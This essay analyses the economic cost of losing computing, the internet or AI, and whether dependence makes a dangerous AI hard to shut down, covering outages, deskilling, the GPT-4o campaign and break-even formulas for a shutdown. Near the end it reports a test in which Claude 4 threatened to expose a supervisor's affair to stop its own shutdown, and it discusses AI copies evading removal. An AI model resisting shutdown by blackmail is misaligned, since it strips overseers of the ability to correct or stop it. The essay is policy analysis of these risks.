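The digital economy's share of output is a poor guide to the effect of losing it, because output could fall by more than that share. ITIF's *US Digital Economy Output Reached 18 Percent of GDP in 2024* (2026) uses a broad definition that includes advertising and online shops. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis used a narrower definition and estimated about 10% for 2022.

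Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result in economics, seems to support this. It states that in an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity changes total output in proportion to the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry's sales equal 10% of GDP and its productivity falls by 1%, total output falls by about 0.1%.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows why sales are a poor guide to the harm from large losses. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of American GDP, so a small loss to either should do equal harm. But losing most of the electricity would be far worse than losing most of Walmart, because shoppers can go to another shop, while most factories can't run on anything else.

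When an input that people can't easily replace becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers spend a growing share of their money on it. Each further loss therefore does more damage than the one before. Allowing for this raises Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the harm done by the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily other inputs can replace a scarce one. If σ is zero, no replacement is possible, just as extra engines don't help a carmaker that has run out of wheels. Let a be the input's share of the economy and g the fraction of the input that is left after the loss. In a standard model, the fraction of output that remains is:

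[a × g^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose that computing has a 10% share and that people lose 90% of it, so a and g are both 0.1. If σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1, and the fraction that remains is:

1 ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.1 + 0.9) = 1 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 53%

Output falls by about 47%, nearly five times computing's share of the economy. Other values of σ give very different results, especially when the loss is large:

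| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output if people lose 20% of the input | Fall in output if they lose 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 89% |
| 0 (no substitution) | 20% | 90% |

(At exactly 0 and 1 the formula itself breaks down, and the table gives the values it approaches.)

Nobody knows the right elasticity for computing, and it would change with time. On the first morning, a bank without computers can do almost nothing. A year later, it might have clerks, ledgers and a way to settle payments with other banks. The loss could then shrink from the figures near the bottom of the table towards those at the top, even if no computers were restored. The model also assumes that all the other workers and machines stay in use, which is too optimistic for the first few weeks.

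### Germany without Russian gas

In 2022, economists argued publicly about substitution, and millions of jobs seemed to be at stake. Germany was buying about 55% of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine, and many people wanted to stop the purchases immediately. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) compares the forecasts with what happened. Moll and Schularick had helped write one of those forecasts, so they were not neutral judges.

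That forecast put the cost of an immediate cutoff at 1% to 3% of output in the first year, but the government kept buying the gas. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%. The head of an industry-financed think tank warned that unemployment could rise by 2.5 to 3 million people, over 5% of the labour force, and the head of the chemical company BASF suggested that a cutoff could destroy the economy.

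Russia then stopped most of the supply itself, cutting deliveries sharply from June and shutting its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Germans used about 20% less gas than in previous years. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. The economy grew by nearly 2% in 2022 as a whole, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Production fell by up to 20% in industries that use a lot of gas, such as chemicals and glass, but the rest of industry was hardly affected.

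German firms and households adapted in dozens of ways. Companies bought gas from other countries, imported products that take a lot of gas to make, and in at least one case switched glass furnaces to oil. Gas was only about 1% of the economy, so even a limited ability to replace it greatly reduced the damage. In the model, a 20% loss of gas reduces output by 20% if nothing can be substituted for gas (σ = 0), but by only 2.7% if a little substitution is possible (σ = 0.05).

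*The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo* (Geerolf, 2023) argues that the method behind the optimistic forecasts was strongly biased towards small losses. Estimated losses from the whole energy crisis, which involved more than the loss of Russian gas, go as high as 4% of GDP in one year. Even so, the forecasts of a 12% fall and millions more unemployed were far too pessimistic.

Moll and colleagues think the pessimists judged the economy by what was possible in a single factory. A manager may know that a furnace can't run without gas and forget that the factory's customers can buy glass from abroad. A furnace that nobody could convert to another fuel overnight might also be quite easy to convert in six months. Koster may be making the same mistake when he predicts that the world economy would collapse if Google went down for a month. Google's customers would suffer badly, but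 many would find other ways to send messages and keep accounts.

Germany's experience is less reassuring about a global loss of computing. German companies could buy from countries that still had gas, but after a global shutdown no country would still have computing. Germany also lost a much smaller part of its supply. If it had lost 90% of its gas, with the same 1% share and the same elasticity of 0.05, the model's loss would have been 87% instead of 2.7%.

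### Which jobs would go and which would return

IAB, the trade body for online advertising, estimated in *Measuring the Digital Economy* (2025) that about 28.4 million American jobs depended on the internet in 2024. Of these, 11.2 million were directly in the digital economy, and the rest were in supporting sectors such as banking, retail and education. IAB counted 17.6 million in 2020, but part of the growth may be existing work that moved online.

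The American labour force had about 168 million people in 2024, nearly 7 million of them unemployed. If all 11.2 million direct jobs disappeared and nothing replaced them, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 11%. If all 28.4 million disappeared, it would reach about 21%. Unemployment peaked at roughly 25% in 1933, during the Great Depression, and at 14.8% in April 2020, during the pandemic.

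In the first weeks, actual unemployment could be higher than 21%, because a factory or restaurant that doesn't depend directly on the internet may still close if it can't get paid or receive supplies. Many of those workers could return once their employers found a way to operate again.

American unemployment fell much faster after the 2020 peak than after 1933. It stayed above 14% for the rest of the 1930s. In April 2020, about 18 million of the 23 million unemployed people were on temporary layoff, and by December the rate was below 7%.

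After a permanent loss of the internet, a cook might be back at work within a month, as many were in 2020, but people who maintain cloud services would have to change occupations. Some would become bank clerks, couriers or travel agents, who would again be in high demand.

But the quick recovery of 2020 relied partly on the internet. Many office staff could work from home, and the government sent money straight to people's bank accounts. In a global computing shutdown, the government would have to print cheques or deliver cash while banks and the postal service were also struggling.

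In the long run, a country could have plenty of jobs and still be much poorer. A computer can calculate a company's wages in a few seconds, but the same work might keep a dozen clerks busy all week. Those clerks would have jobs, but they couldn't also teach children or build houses. After a year without electricity, there might be more farm work than people able to do it.

### Food after a lasting loss of electricity

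The most detailed studies of survival come from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a group that researches how to feed everybody after a global catastrophe. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much wheat, corn, rice and soy farmers could grow if the whole world lost its electricity. These four crops provide 57% of the calories people eat.

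They divided the world's farmland into small squares and used existing data to work out how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. They then removed what farmers would lose:

1. In the first year, farmers have no electric irrigation pumps and only about a tenth of the usual artificial fertiliser and pesticides, from stocks. They still have enough diesel for their tractors.
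2. From the second year, they have no fuel, artificial fertiliser or pesticides. Cattle pull the ploughs and provide manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Crop yields would fall most where farmers use the most machinery and chemicals. By the second year, they would be down almost 48% in North America and up to 75% in parts of central Europe, compared with an average of about 26% in Africa.

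The real losses could be larger, because *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* leaves out improved seeds, for which the researchers had no good worldwide data, and assumes that some transport continues. The model also has at least one strange result, that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides.

Losing nearly half the harvest wouldn't necessarily starve half the world. People directly eat only about 55% of the calories in the world's crops, and most of the rest goes to animals and fuel. If yields fell by 45% and people ate the entire harvest themselves, they would get about as many calories directly from crops as they do now. But they would lose most of their meat, milk and eggs, and they would have very few working vehicles to move grain to the cities.

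Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) examine this distribution problem in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*. Their model links the grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce, and they checked it against the Venezuelan blackouts. If a cyberattack disabled the American grid for a few weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably be enough calories for everyone if they shared food fairly. If recovery took a year, famine could follow.

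It is a large assumption that people would share food fairly, given how quickly looting spread in Venezuela. The length of the blackout also matters more for hunger than for lost output, because people can't make up for a month without food by eating more later.

In *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (2016), Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues find that nearly everybody could still have water, shelter, basic health care and transport in the short and medium term. They consider food the biggest challenge.

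### The claim that nine in ten Americans would die

American politicians and officials have often repeated a far worse prediction, that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year if the grid collapsed. At the 2008 hearing, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described the then-unpublished novel *One Second After*, in which a nuclear pulse destroys the country's infrastructure and 90% of the population is dead a year later. When he asked Graham whether this was realistic, Graham answered, "We think that is in the correct range."

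Graham acknowledged that nobody had experienced such a loss in a country of 300 million people. He reasoned that about 30 million Americans, a tenth of the population, could probably survive in a basically rural economy. According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, later told a Senate committee that two-thirds of Americans would die within about a year by one estimate, and 90% by another.

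Weiss and Weiss looked for the source of the 90% claim and found no published model behind it. They also say that the commission's chairman, Graham, gave no estimate of deaths in testimony. However, Graham did endorse one in a spoken answer to Bartlett.

History is a reason to doubt Graham's figure of 30 million. In 1900, the United States had 76 million people and exported food, even though very few farms had electricity or tractors. But farmers then had millions of working horses and knew how to use them, so the country couldn't return to 1900 farming methods in one season.

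Moersdorf and colleagues' results also suggest that poor harvests alone probably would not kill nine in ten Americans. Even if yields fell by almost half, American farmers would grow a great deal of food, including the corn that now goes to livestock and fuel. For 90% of Americans to die, most of that food would have to never reach people, or disease and violence would have to kill enormous numbers of people. A year without power could still kill many millions of Americans, but there is no sound basis for a more exact number.

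### Could people go back to 1990?

A common objection to these fears is that people managed without the internet quite recently. In 1990, before the web opened to the public, American unemployment averaged 5.6%, so an economy without the public internet can clearly provide jobs for nearly everybody. Output per person was about three-fifths of what it is now, but most people at the time did not regard that as hardship.

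The comparison with 1990 fits only the loss of the internet, because the economy already depended on computers by then. Banks kept their accounts on them, supermarkets scanned barcodes, and card companies checked payments over private lines. An economy without computers would have to be compared with that of the 1940s, and one without a power grid with that of the 19th century, when the world had fewer than 1.7 billion people to feed. It now has more than 8 billion.

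Even if only the internet were lost, people could not fall back on much of what they used in 1990, because they have dismantled it. Banks have closed branches, shops and factories keep smaller stocks, and telephone companies in many countries are removing the copper networks that worked without the internet. Koster adds that libraries have fewer librarians and smaller collections, so a disconnected town might have trouble even educating its children.

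This is a good reason to expect a slow and painful change, but a weaker reason to think people could never get back to 1990 living standards. They would have some advantages over people in 1990. A cheap laptop can do the work of a bank's mainframe from that time, and a pocket-sized disk can store more text than a large library.

The shortage of skills would be worse in some trades than in others. People can learn to take cash in an afternoon, but running a national payment system with couriers and disks requires people who know where such systems go wrong. Many of the people who ran those systems are still alive, but someone who was 25 in 1990 is now about 61.

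## Does dependence stop people from shutting a system down?

Dependence can keep a dangerous system running even if people know how to stop it and could survive without it. Sourbut counts dependence among the properties that make a system hard to unplug and describes two effects. Removing the system would harm things people value, which makes a shutdown less attractive even to those who want the system stopped. The harm would also fall on particular people, who then have a reason to oppose the shutdown.

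Suppose a health minister learns that the AI agent scheduling operations in every hospital may be unsafe. Stopping it would delay thousands of operations, so a minister who cares about patients might reasonably hesitate. The company that sells the agent would lose its income and might go to court, even if the minister had no doubts. A spare scheduling system would help the patients, and compensation could end the company's opposition, but neither measure would do both.

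### Who is "we"?

Who can decide to shut down an AI depends on who runs it and where. If one company runs the model, a few executives can stop it. If agents use an open-weight model on private computers around the world, the decision belongs to thousands of owners and dozens of governments. The people who can stop a system are often not the ones it endangers. In Colgan and colleagues' imaginary case, the data-centre operator could turn off the agent's servers but risked a lawsuit, while the hospitals under attack could only ask for help.

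The people who would pay for a shutdown may also be better organised than those who would benefit. If stopping a system cost 1,000 companies $1 million each, and made 300 million people safer by an amount that each valued at $10, the benefit would be $3 billion, three times the cost. But each company would have good reason to hire lawyers, while hardly anybody would campaign for $10. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger ones.

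Sourbut sees this problem in climate policy, where the danger is relatively clear, and expects agreement to be harder when the danger is ambiguous. Companies that would lose money from an AI shutdown could sincerely doubt that it was necessary, and they might be right.

### What banks show about letting go

Governments have faced a similar choice with banks that were "too big to fail", whose collapse would do so much harm to others that officials felt obliged to rescue them. The phrase became popular after American regulators rescued Continental Illinois in 1984. About 2,300 smaller banks had money there, and regulators feared that many would fail with it. They had to decide before anyone had estimated the losses. Congressional staff later estimated that even if Continental's creditors had lost a tenth of their money, none of those banks would have lost all its capital.

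In September 2008, American officials let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt after failing to find a buyer. Nobody knew who would lose money or how much, and lenders around the world stopped trusting one another. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG to prevent another collapse. Yet ten days after Lehman failed, regulators seized Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets. They sold its banking business to JPMorgan Chase that night, and customers could use their accounts the next morning.

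Regulators could close Washington Mutual because they had clear legal powers and a buyer that could serve its customers immediately. Large banks must now write "living wills", plans for closing them without a rescue. These plans help only if officials are willing to use them. Switzerland had one for Credit Suisse in 2023, but officials thought using it during a banking panic was too risky and instead arranged a sale to UBS with state support.

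Replacing an AI would be harder in one respect. A new owner could safely use Washington Mutual's branches, staff and computers, but a dangerous model would still be dangerous if another company ran it. Its users would need a different model or a way to work without one.

### Depending on AI rather than on the internet

The four-step argument is about dependence on the internet and on computing. Dependence on AI is a separate problem, because it can make even a targeted shutdown expensive. In 2020 people relied heavily on the internet and very little on language models, so stopping every language model would have cost almost nothing. The cost now depends on how much has to stop and what can replace it:

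| What stops | What people could use instead |
|---|---|
| One model | Another model from the same company |
| One company's models | Rival or open-weight models |
| All advanced AI | Human workers and ordinary software |
| The internet | Couriers, private lines and computers that work offline |

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for RAND, cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter were using AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five had mature arrangements for governing them. The figures would be lower for companies in general. Programmers rely on AI more than most workers do. In a 2025 survey by the website Stack Overflow, about half of professional developers used AI tools every day, and the share has probably risen since. Good figures for hospitals, power companies and other essential services are much harder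 to find.

Using a tool every day doesn't show how much work would stop without it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of programmers at Microsoft, reviews earlier experiments. In most of them, participants worked faster with AI. In one exception, 16 developers took 19% longer with AI. That experiment used tools from early 2025. Today's agents are much stronger, so losing them would probably slow programmers down more.

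### When the AI services went down

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Claude's problems began at 6:23 a.m. California time, according to Monitor's Slovenian news report *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), and ended at 9:16. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. A routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT from 7:43 to 8:17, and more errors followed.

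Many people treat these services as backups for one another, which works only if they fail at different times. If each of three services were down 1% of the time and their failures were independent, all three would be down together for about half a minute a year. On 3 September, all three had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, more than 60 years' worth at that rate. The comparison is rough because the outages were partial, but it gives reason to doubt that the failures are independent.

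Nobody has confirmed a common cause for the outages. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, had an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so some other companies relied on the same site. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, suggests that users leaving one service may have overloaded the next. It also reports that Claude's Sonnet model kept working while the larger Opus model produced errors, so some users could have switched models without leaving Anthropic.

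Overloading could be a serious problem in a deliberate shutdown. Suppose authorities stop a company that normally handles 40% of all requests, and its rivals handle the other 60% using 80% of their capacity. The rivals could take on only another 15% of the original total, leaving 25% unanswered even if every customer had a contract with a second provider.

Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped. This is only mildly reassuring, because people can postpone most work for a few hours, especially if they expect the service to return. Another Claude outage, on 29 September, was even shorter. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) records that most services recovered within an hour, although some messages may not have been saved. A shutdown lasting weeks would test people's dependence much more severely.

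Short outages have become common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes Ookla's analysis of complaints about four AI services in the United States. Ookla, the company behind the fault-reporting site Downdetector, counted the days when a service received more than ten times its usual number. It found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Part of the increase may come from growth in users, because Ookla compared each day with the service's median for the whole period. A service that gained many users would get more complaints later even if it was no less reliable.

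### Can people still do the work themselves?

Italy provided an early test in the spring of 2023, when its data-protection regulator had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to study programmers' activity on GitHub, a site where people share and develop code. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that they found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' work, although users closed fewer "issues" (reported faults and other tasks). Less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT.

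The ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, so people had barely had time to depend on it, and some got around the block. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for lost skills more directly in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

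That is a fall of about a fifth, and it suggests that a skill can weaken within months. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. The fall could also plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

AI can also keep people from learning a skill in the first place. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students, Bastani and colleagues (2025) let some classes practise mathematics with a chatbot. Those students scored 48% higher in practice than students without it, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took unaided. Another chatbot largely avoided this harm. It gave hints, which teachers had helped prepare, instead of answers.

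An experienced doctor who is out of practice may regain their skills quickly, but somebody who has never done the job without AI needs training. Suppose 4% of a profession retires each year and all the replacements have only ever worked with AI. After ten years, 40% of the profession would never have worked without it, and fewer people would be able to teach them.

### Gradual Disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose the ability to reverse course without any AI rebelling or seizing power. Joy's essay quoted a similar prediction, but *Gradual Disempowerment* explains more carefully how it might happen.

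Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Workers can strike, taxpayers can demand a say in how governments spend their money, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does most of the work, generates most of the tax revenue and runs the security services, people lose this influence, although they may still have the vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

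Competition makes growing dependence on AI hard to stop. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that lets AI make them faster, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend those profits lobbying against limits.

Governments could tax AI companies and give people who had lost their jobs money to live on, but those people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more valuable a forbidden use is, the more people will try to get around the limit. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

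Dependence is worrying because there may never be a moment when anyone has an obvious reason to order a shutdown. The economy could grow throughout, and each AI system could do what its owner asked. By the time most people wanted to reverse course, they might no longer be able to threaten a strike or have the skills to manage without AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which losing influence leads to further loss, but no feedback that slows the process. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, perhaps long before it can replace them, and thinks fear of what is coming could itself cause major social conflict. Human influence might then recover, or follow different paths in different countries, instead of declining smoothly.

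Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced AI could predict and prevent protest. That reply applies only once AI is running the police and the army. Until then, people would keep most of their present influence, so Jedlička's objection is strong for the early years. But AI would also have done them the least harm in those years, so they would have less reason to resist.

Another objection is that some people would still own the AI companies and could order a change. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the owners could supervise so much fast and complicated work. They also cite an argument that wealth does not guarantee power when technology changes quickly, as when the English landed aristocracy lost much of its power to industrialists.

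Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing work to AI does not by itself disempower anybody, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Checking whether they have kept these is more useful than asking how much work AI does. A city whose buses all drive themselves could still have retrained drivers and working steering wheels, while a city with far less automation might have neither.

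### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People may also oppose a shutdown because they are fond of the system. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users who had treated GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist called its successors cold and soulless. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning". The strong reaction led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back for paying users.

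*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the "Keep4o" campaign. In 402 of them (27%), users expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o. Only 93 of those (23%) also described needing it for work. Other users had spent months adapting their work to the model, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". People who chose to post are not typical of all users, so these shares don't measure how common attachment was among all users.

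People who miss a companion may not be satisfied with a better replacement, though people who need a tool may be. But *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which classifies about 57,000 posts, also finds many complaints about OpenAI's conduct, the notice it gave and the options for moving to another model. Longer notice might have reduced these complaints, but an emergency would leave no time for it.

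OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the campaign only delayed its retirement by about six months. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), supporters were still campaigning in October. One proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights so that people could keep using it without the company's help.

Publishing the weights would also make the model impossible to recall. That might matter little for GPT-4o, which is weak by current standards, but a similar campaign for a dangerous model could remove the only way to shut it down. This could happen even if the model had no goal of surviving. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to respond well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Sourbut expects emotional dependence to cause perhaps as much resistance to shutdown as economic dependence, and therefore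 sees large risks in letting people regard AI systems as friends or partners.

### Costly stops that people have accepted

Societies sometimes give up things they depend on. Japan got nearly 30% of its electricity from nuclear power before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. By May 2012 every reactor in the country was off, and apart from two that ran for about a year, they stayed off until August 2015. Power companies burned more imported gas and oil, and people used less electricity. The shutdown was expensive, and Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the resulting rise in electricity prices caused more deaths than the accident itself, because people heated their homes less.

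Japan could do this because it had spare power stations that burned other fuels. The rules also made stopping easier than continuing. Reactors had to shut down for regular inspections, and after the disaster, operators in practice needed the consent of local leaders to restart them, so nobody had to order all the reactors off at once. A licence that expires unless renewed could have the same effect on an AI system, because its supporters would have to win approval to keep it running. However, officials might have to stop an AI before it had caused a disaster like the one Japan had already seen.

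AI companies have also stopped work when doing so was costly, as OpenAI did when it paused its most advanced training in September. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, customers could turn to its other models or to rivals. Such alternatives make it much easier to give up any one model.

Competition helps less if all the leading models share the dangerous ability. Customers who switched would only be moving to another dangerous model, and each company would be reluctant to stop before its rivals did. Dependence therefore gives a single model little protection from being shut down, but it protects advanced AI as a whole much more.

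### How to depend less

Jackson expects harmful AI accidents to become a normal part of life and recommends that everyone from households to governments prepare for them. Several of these preparations would also make a shutdown less disruptive. Jackson says operators of power, water and communications systems should keep ways to run them without AI, such as manual controls or older software, even though maintaining these costs money. Businesses should include AI failures in the plans they already make for storms and power cuts, and a household that lets an AI agent manage its money should keep some in an account the agent can't reach.

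Data-centre operators could reduce the harm to bystanders if they could identify and stop a single program. A hospital would then keep its records when another customer's agent went wrong. Jackson notes that operators often struggle to tell which customer's AI is causing trouble, because so many customers' programs run in the same building. Spare capacity at rival AI companies would also help. In the earlier example, the rivals would need enough spare chips to take on 40% of all requests instead of 15%, which would mean leaving a lot of expensive hardware unused.

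A fallback is of little use if nobody has practised it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could weaken their skills. Hospitals could similarly have doctors do some examinations without AI, and an office could work without its AI agents for one day a month. Practice would also show how much people depend on a system. If a hospital found that it could treat four-fifths of its usual patients without AI, a minister could use that figure in an emergency. The regulators of Continental Illinois had no such figure. The first trials should be small, because a badly planned one could harm patients.

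Jackson argues that such preparations can pay for themselves, since a country or company that suffers less from AI accidents keeps more of the benefits. Suppose AI brings one country $100 billion a year and causes $90 billion of damage, leaving $10 billion. A second country adopts the same AI three years later but suffers 5% less damage, so it keeps $14.5 billion a year. Its total gains overtake the first country's less than ten years after the first country adopted the AI.

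The benefit to a single company is less certain. A supermarket that can take orders without AI will still have empty shelves if its suppliers can't. According to research Jackson cites from after the 11 September 2001 attacks, businesses might not invest in protection if they expect that the companies they are connected to won't. Businesses could agree to prepare together, or governments could require fallbacks for essential services, as many already do by making hospitals keep backup generators.

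## When would a shutdown be worth its cost?

A shutdown can do more harm than it prevents, so refusing to shut down a networked AI is sometimes the right decision. Officials would have to decide without knowing whether the danger was real or whether a shutdown would remove it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a simple formula for combining these two uncertainties with the harm a shutdown would do.

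### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody shuts anything down, and let L be the loss it would cause. Let e be the share of that risk that the shutdown removes. If p is 10% and e is 0.3, for example, the shutdown lowers the probability to 7%. Let C be the cost of the shutdown. On average, shutting down pays if:

p × e × L > C

The break-even probability is therefore:

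p = C/(eL)

In the examples below, L is ten years of world output, a disaster far short of extinction. All the numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Shutdown | Cost, as a share of a year's world output | Share of the risk it removes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 20% | 0.3 | About 7% |
| Global, less effective | 20% | 0.05 | 40% |
| Targeted | 1% | 0.3 | About 0.3% |

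Whether a shutdown would work matters as much as its cost, because halving its effectiveness, e, raises the break-even probability exactly as much as doubling its cost, C. If the global shutdown removed less than 2% of the risk, it would not be worth its cost even if the catastrophe were certain. Debates about shutdowns are mostly about economic ruin, but Vermeer's doubts about last resorts are largely about e, since copies of the AI could keep running on disconnected machines.

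A shutdown can also pass this test and still be the wrong choice. At a p of 10%, the global shutdown in the first row has a net benefit of a tenth of a year's output, compared with nearly three-tenths for the targeted one. The global shutdown would have to remove almost half the risk to be the better option.

The hardest number to estimate is p. Thorstad discusses a test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad thinks few sceptics would deny that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts that we can learn much from this about situations in which an AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. If he is right, an official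 who hears that a model has dodged a stop command should raise p only a little. But p could be high even if the AI didn't resist, because people might not be able to reach all its copies.

### Deaths and extinction

Measuring C in lost output leaves out the people a shutdown would kill. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). A million deaths would then add $10 trillion to the cost, or about 8% of a year's world output, and raise the break-even probability for the first global shutdown from about 7% to about 9%. If C includes deaths, L would also have to include deaths from the catastrophe.

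Even then, the formula gives equal weight to deaths that a shutdown causes and deaths that it prevents. Officials who cut off a hospital's systems can be nearly sure that some patients will die because of their order, while the catastrophe may never happen even if they do nothing. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and a minister who shared this view would want p to be well above the break-even point before ordering a shutdown.

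Extinction is even harder to price. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year of American output per person (about $85,000). At that rate, everybody's death would be a loss of nearly 118 years of output instead of ten, and the break-even probability for the first global shutdown would fall to about 0.6%. That counts only people alive now. Also counting all future generations could make L so large that even a tiny p would justify shutting down the world's computers, which is a good reason to distrust the formula when L is enormous and p is little more than a guess.

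Economists' answers also depend heavily on how much people value becoming richer. In a slide presentation, Jones (2025) asks what risk of human extinction people should accept in return for an AI that brings very fast economic growth. If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the answer is 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, the answer falls to 2% or less, but it rises to about 25% if the AI would also halve death rates from disease.

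Jones's main study is about steady spending to make AI safer, not shutdowns, but the best policy there depends just as much on how effective the spending is. Suppose the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, half of this risk is removable, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year. If a full year's output would remove only a tenth of the removable part, the best policy is to spend nothing. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and spending nothing was best in a third of them.

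### False alarms

Most alarms about rare events are false, even if the test is good. Suppose that 1,000 serious AI incidents occur over ten years and that one of them would lead to catastrophe. A test has a 90% chance of detecting that one and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm for each of the others. It would produce about 11 alarms, ten of them false, so the probability that any given alarm is real would be about 8%.

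That is just above the break-even point for the first global shutdown. Following the formula would therefore mean shutting down the internet about 11 times in ten years, at a total cost of more than two years' output, although ten of the shutdowns would achieve nothing. Probably no government would survive the second one. Gruetzemacher similarly thinks that the most drastic measures, such as cutting off electricity over a wide area, are generally unsuitable for automatic triggers because a false alarm would do so much damage. He thinks they need very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level.

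Gruetzemacher also suggests that drastic measures become justified when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measures would do. Based on the formula, this rule seems to need two corrections. Officials should count only the damage still to come, because a shutdown can't undo past damage, and they should allow for the chance that the shutdown fails. If a shutdown removes only 30% of the risk and costs 20% of a year's output, the expected damage ahead has to be at least about 67% of a year's output to justify it, more than three times the cost.

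### Waiting for better evidence

Officials can often reduce false alarms by investigating first, but the AI may spread while they do so. Suppose they think an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, and a week's investigation would settle the matter. Waiting avoids a pointless shutdown if the alarm is false, but makes the shutdown less effective if it is real. Waiting is better if:

(1 − p) × C > p × (fall in e) × L

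For a global shutdown costing 20% of a year's output, waiting is better unless e would fall by more than 18 percentage points during the week, for instance from 0.3 to below 0.12. For a targeted shutdown costing 1%, acting immediately is better if e would fall by more than 0.9 points. Officials should therefore order a cheap shutdown sooner than an expensive one, even when the same alarm prompts both.

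The faster the copies multiply, the faster e falls. With ten copies and an independent 99% chance of removing each, officials have about a 90% chance of removing them all. If the number of copies doubles every 42 days, a week's delay lowers that chance only to about 89%. If it doubles every day, there will be 1,280 copies after a week and almost no chance of removing them all.

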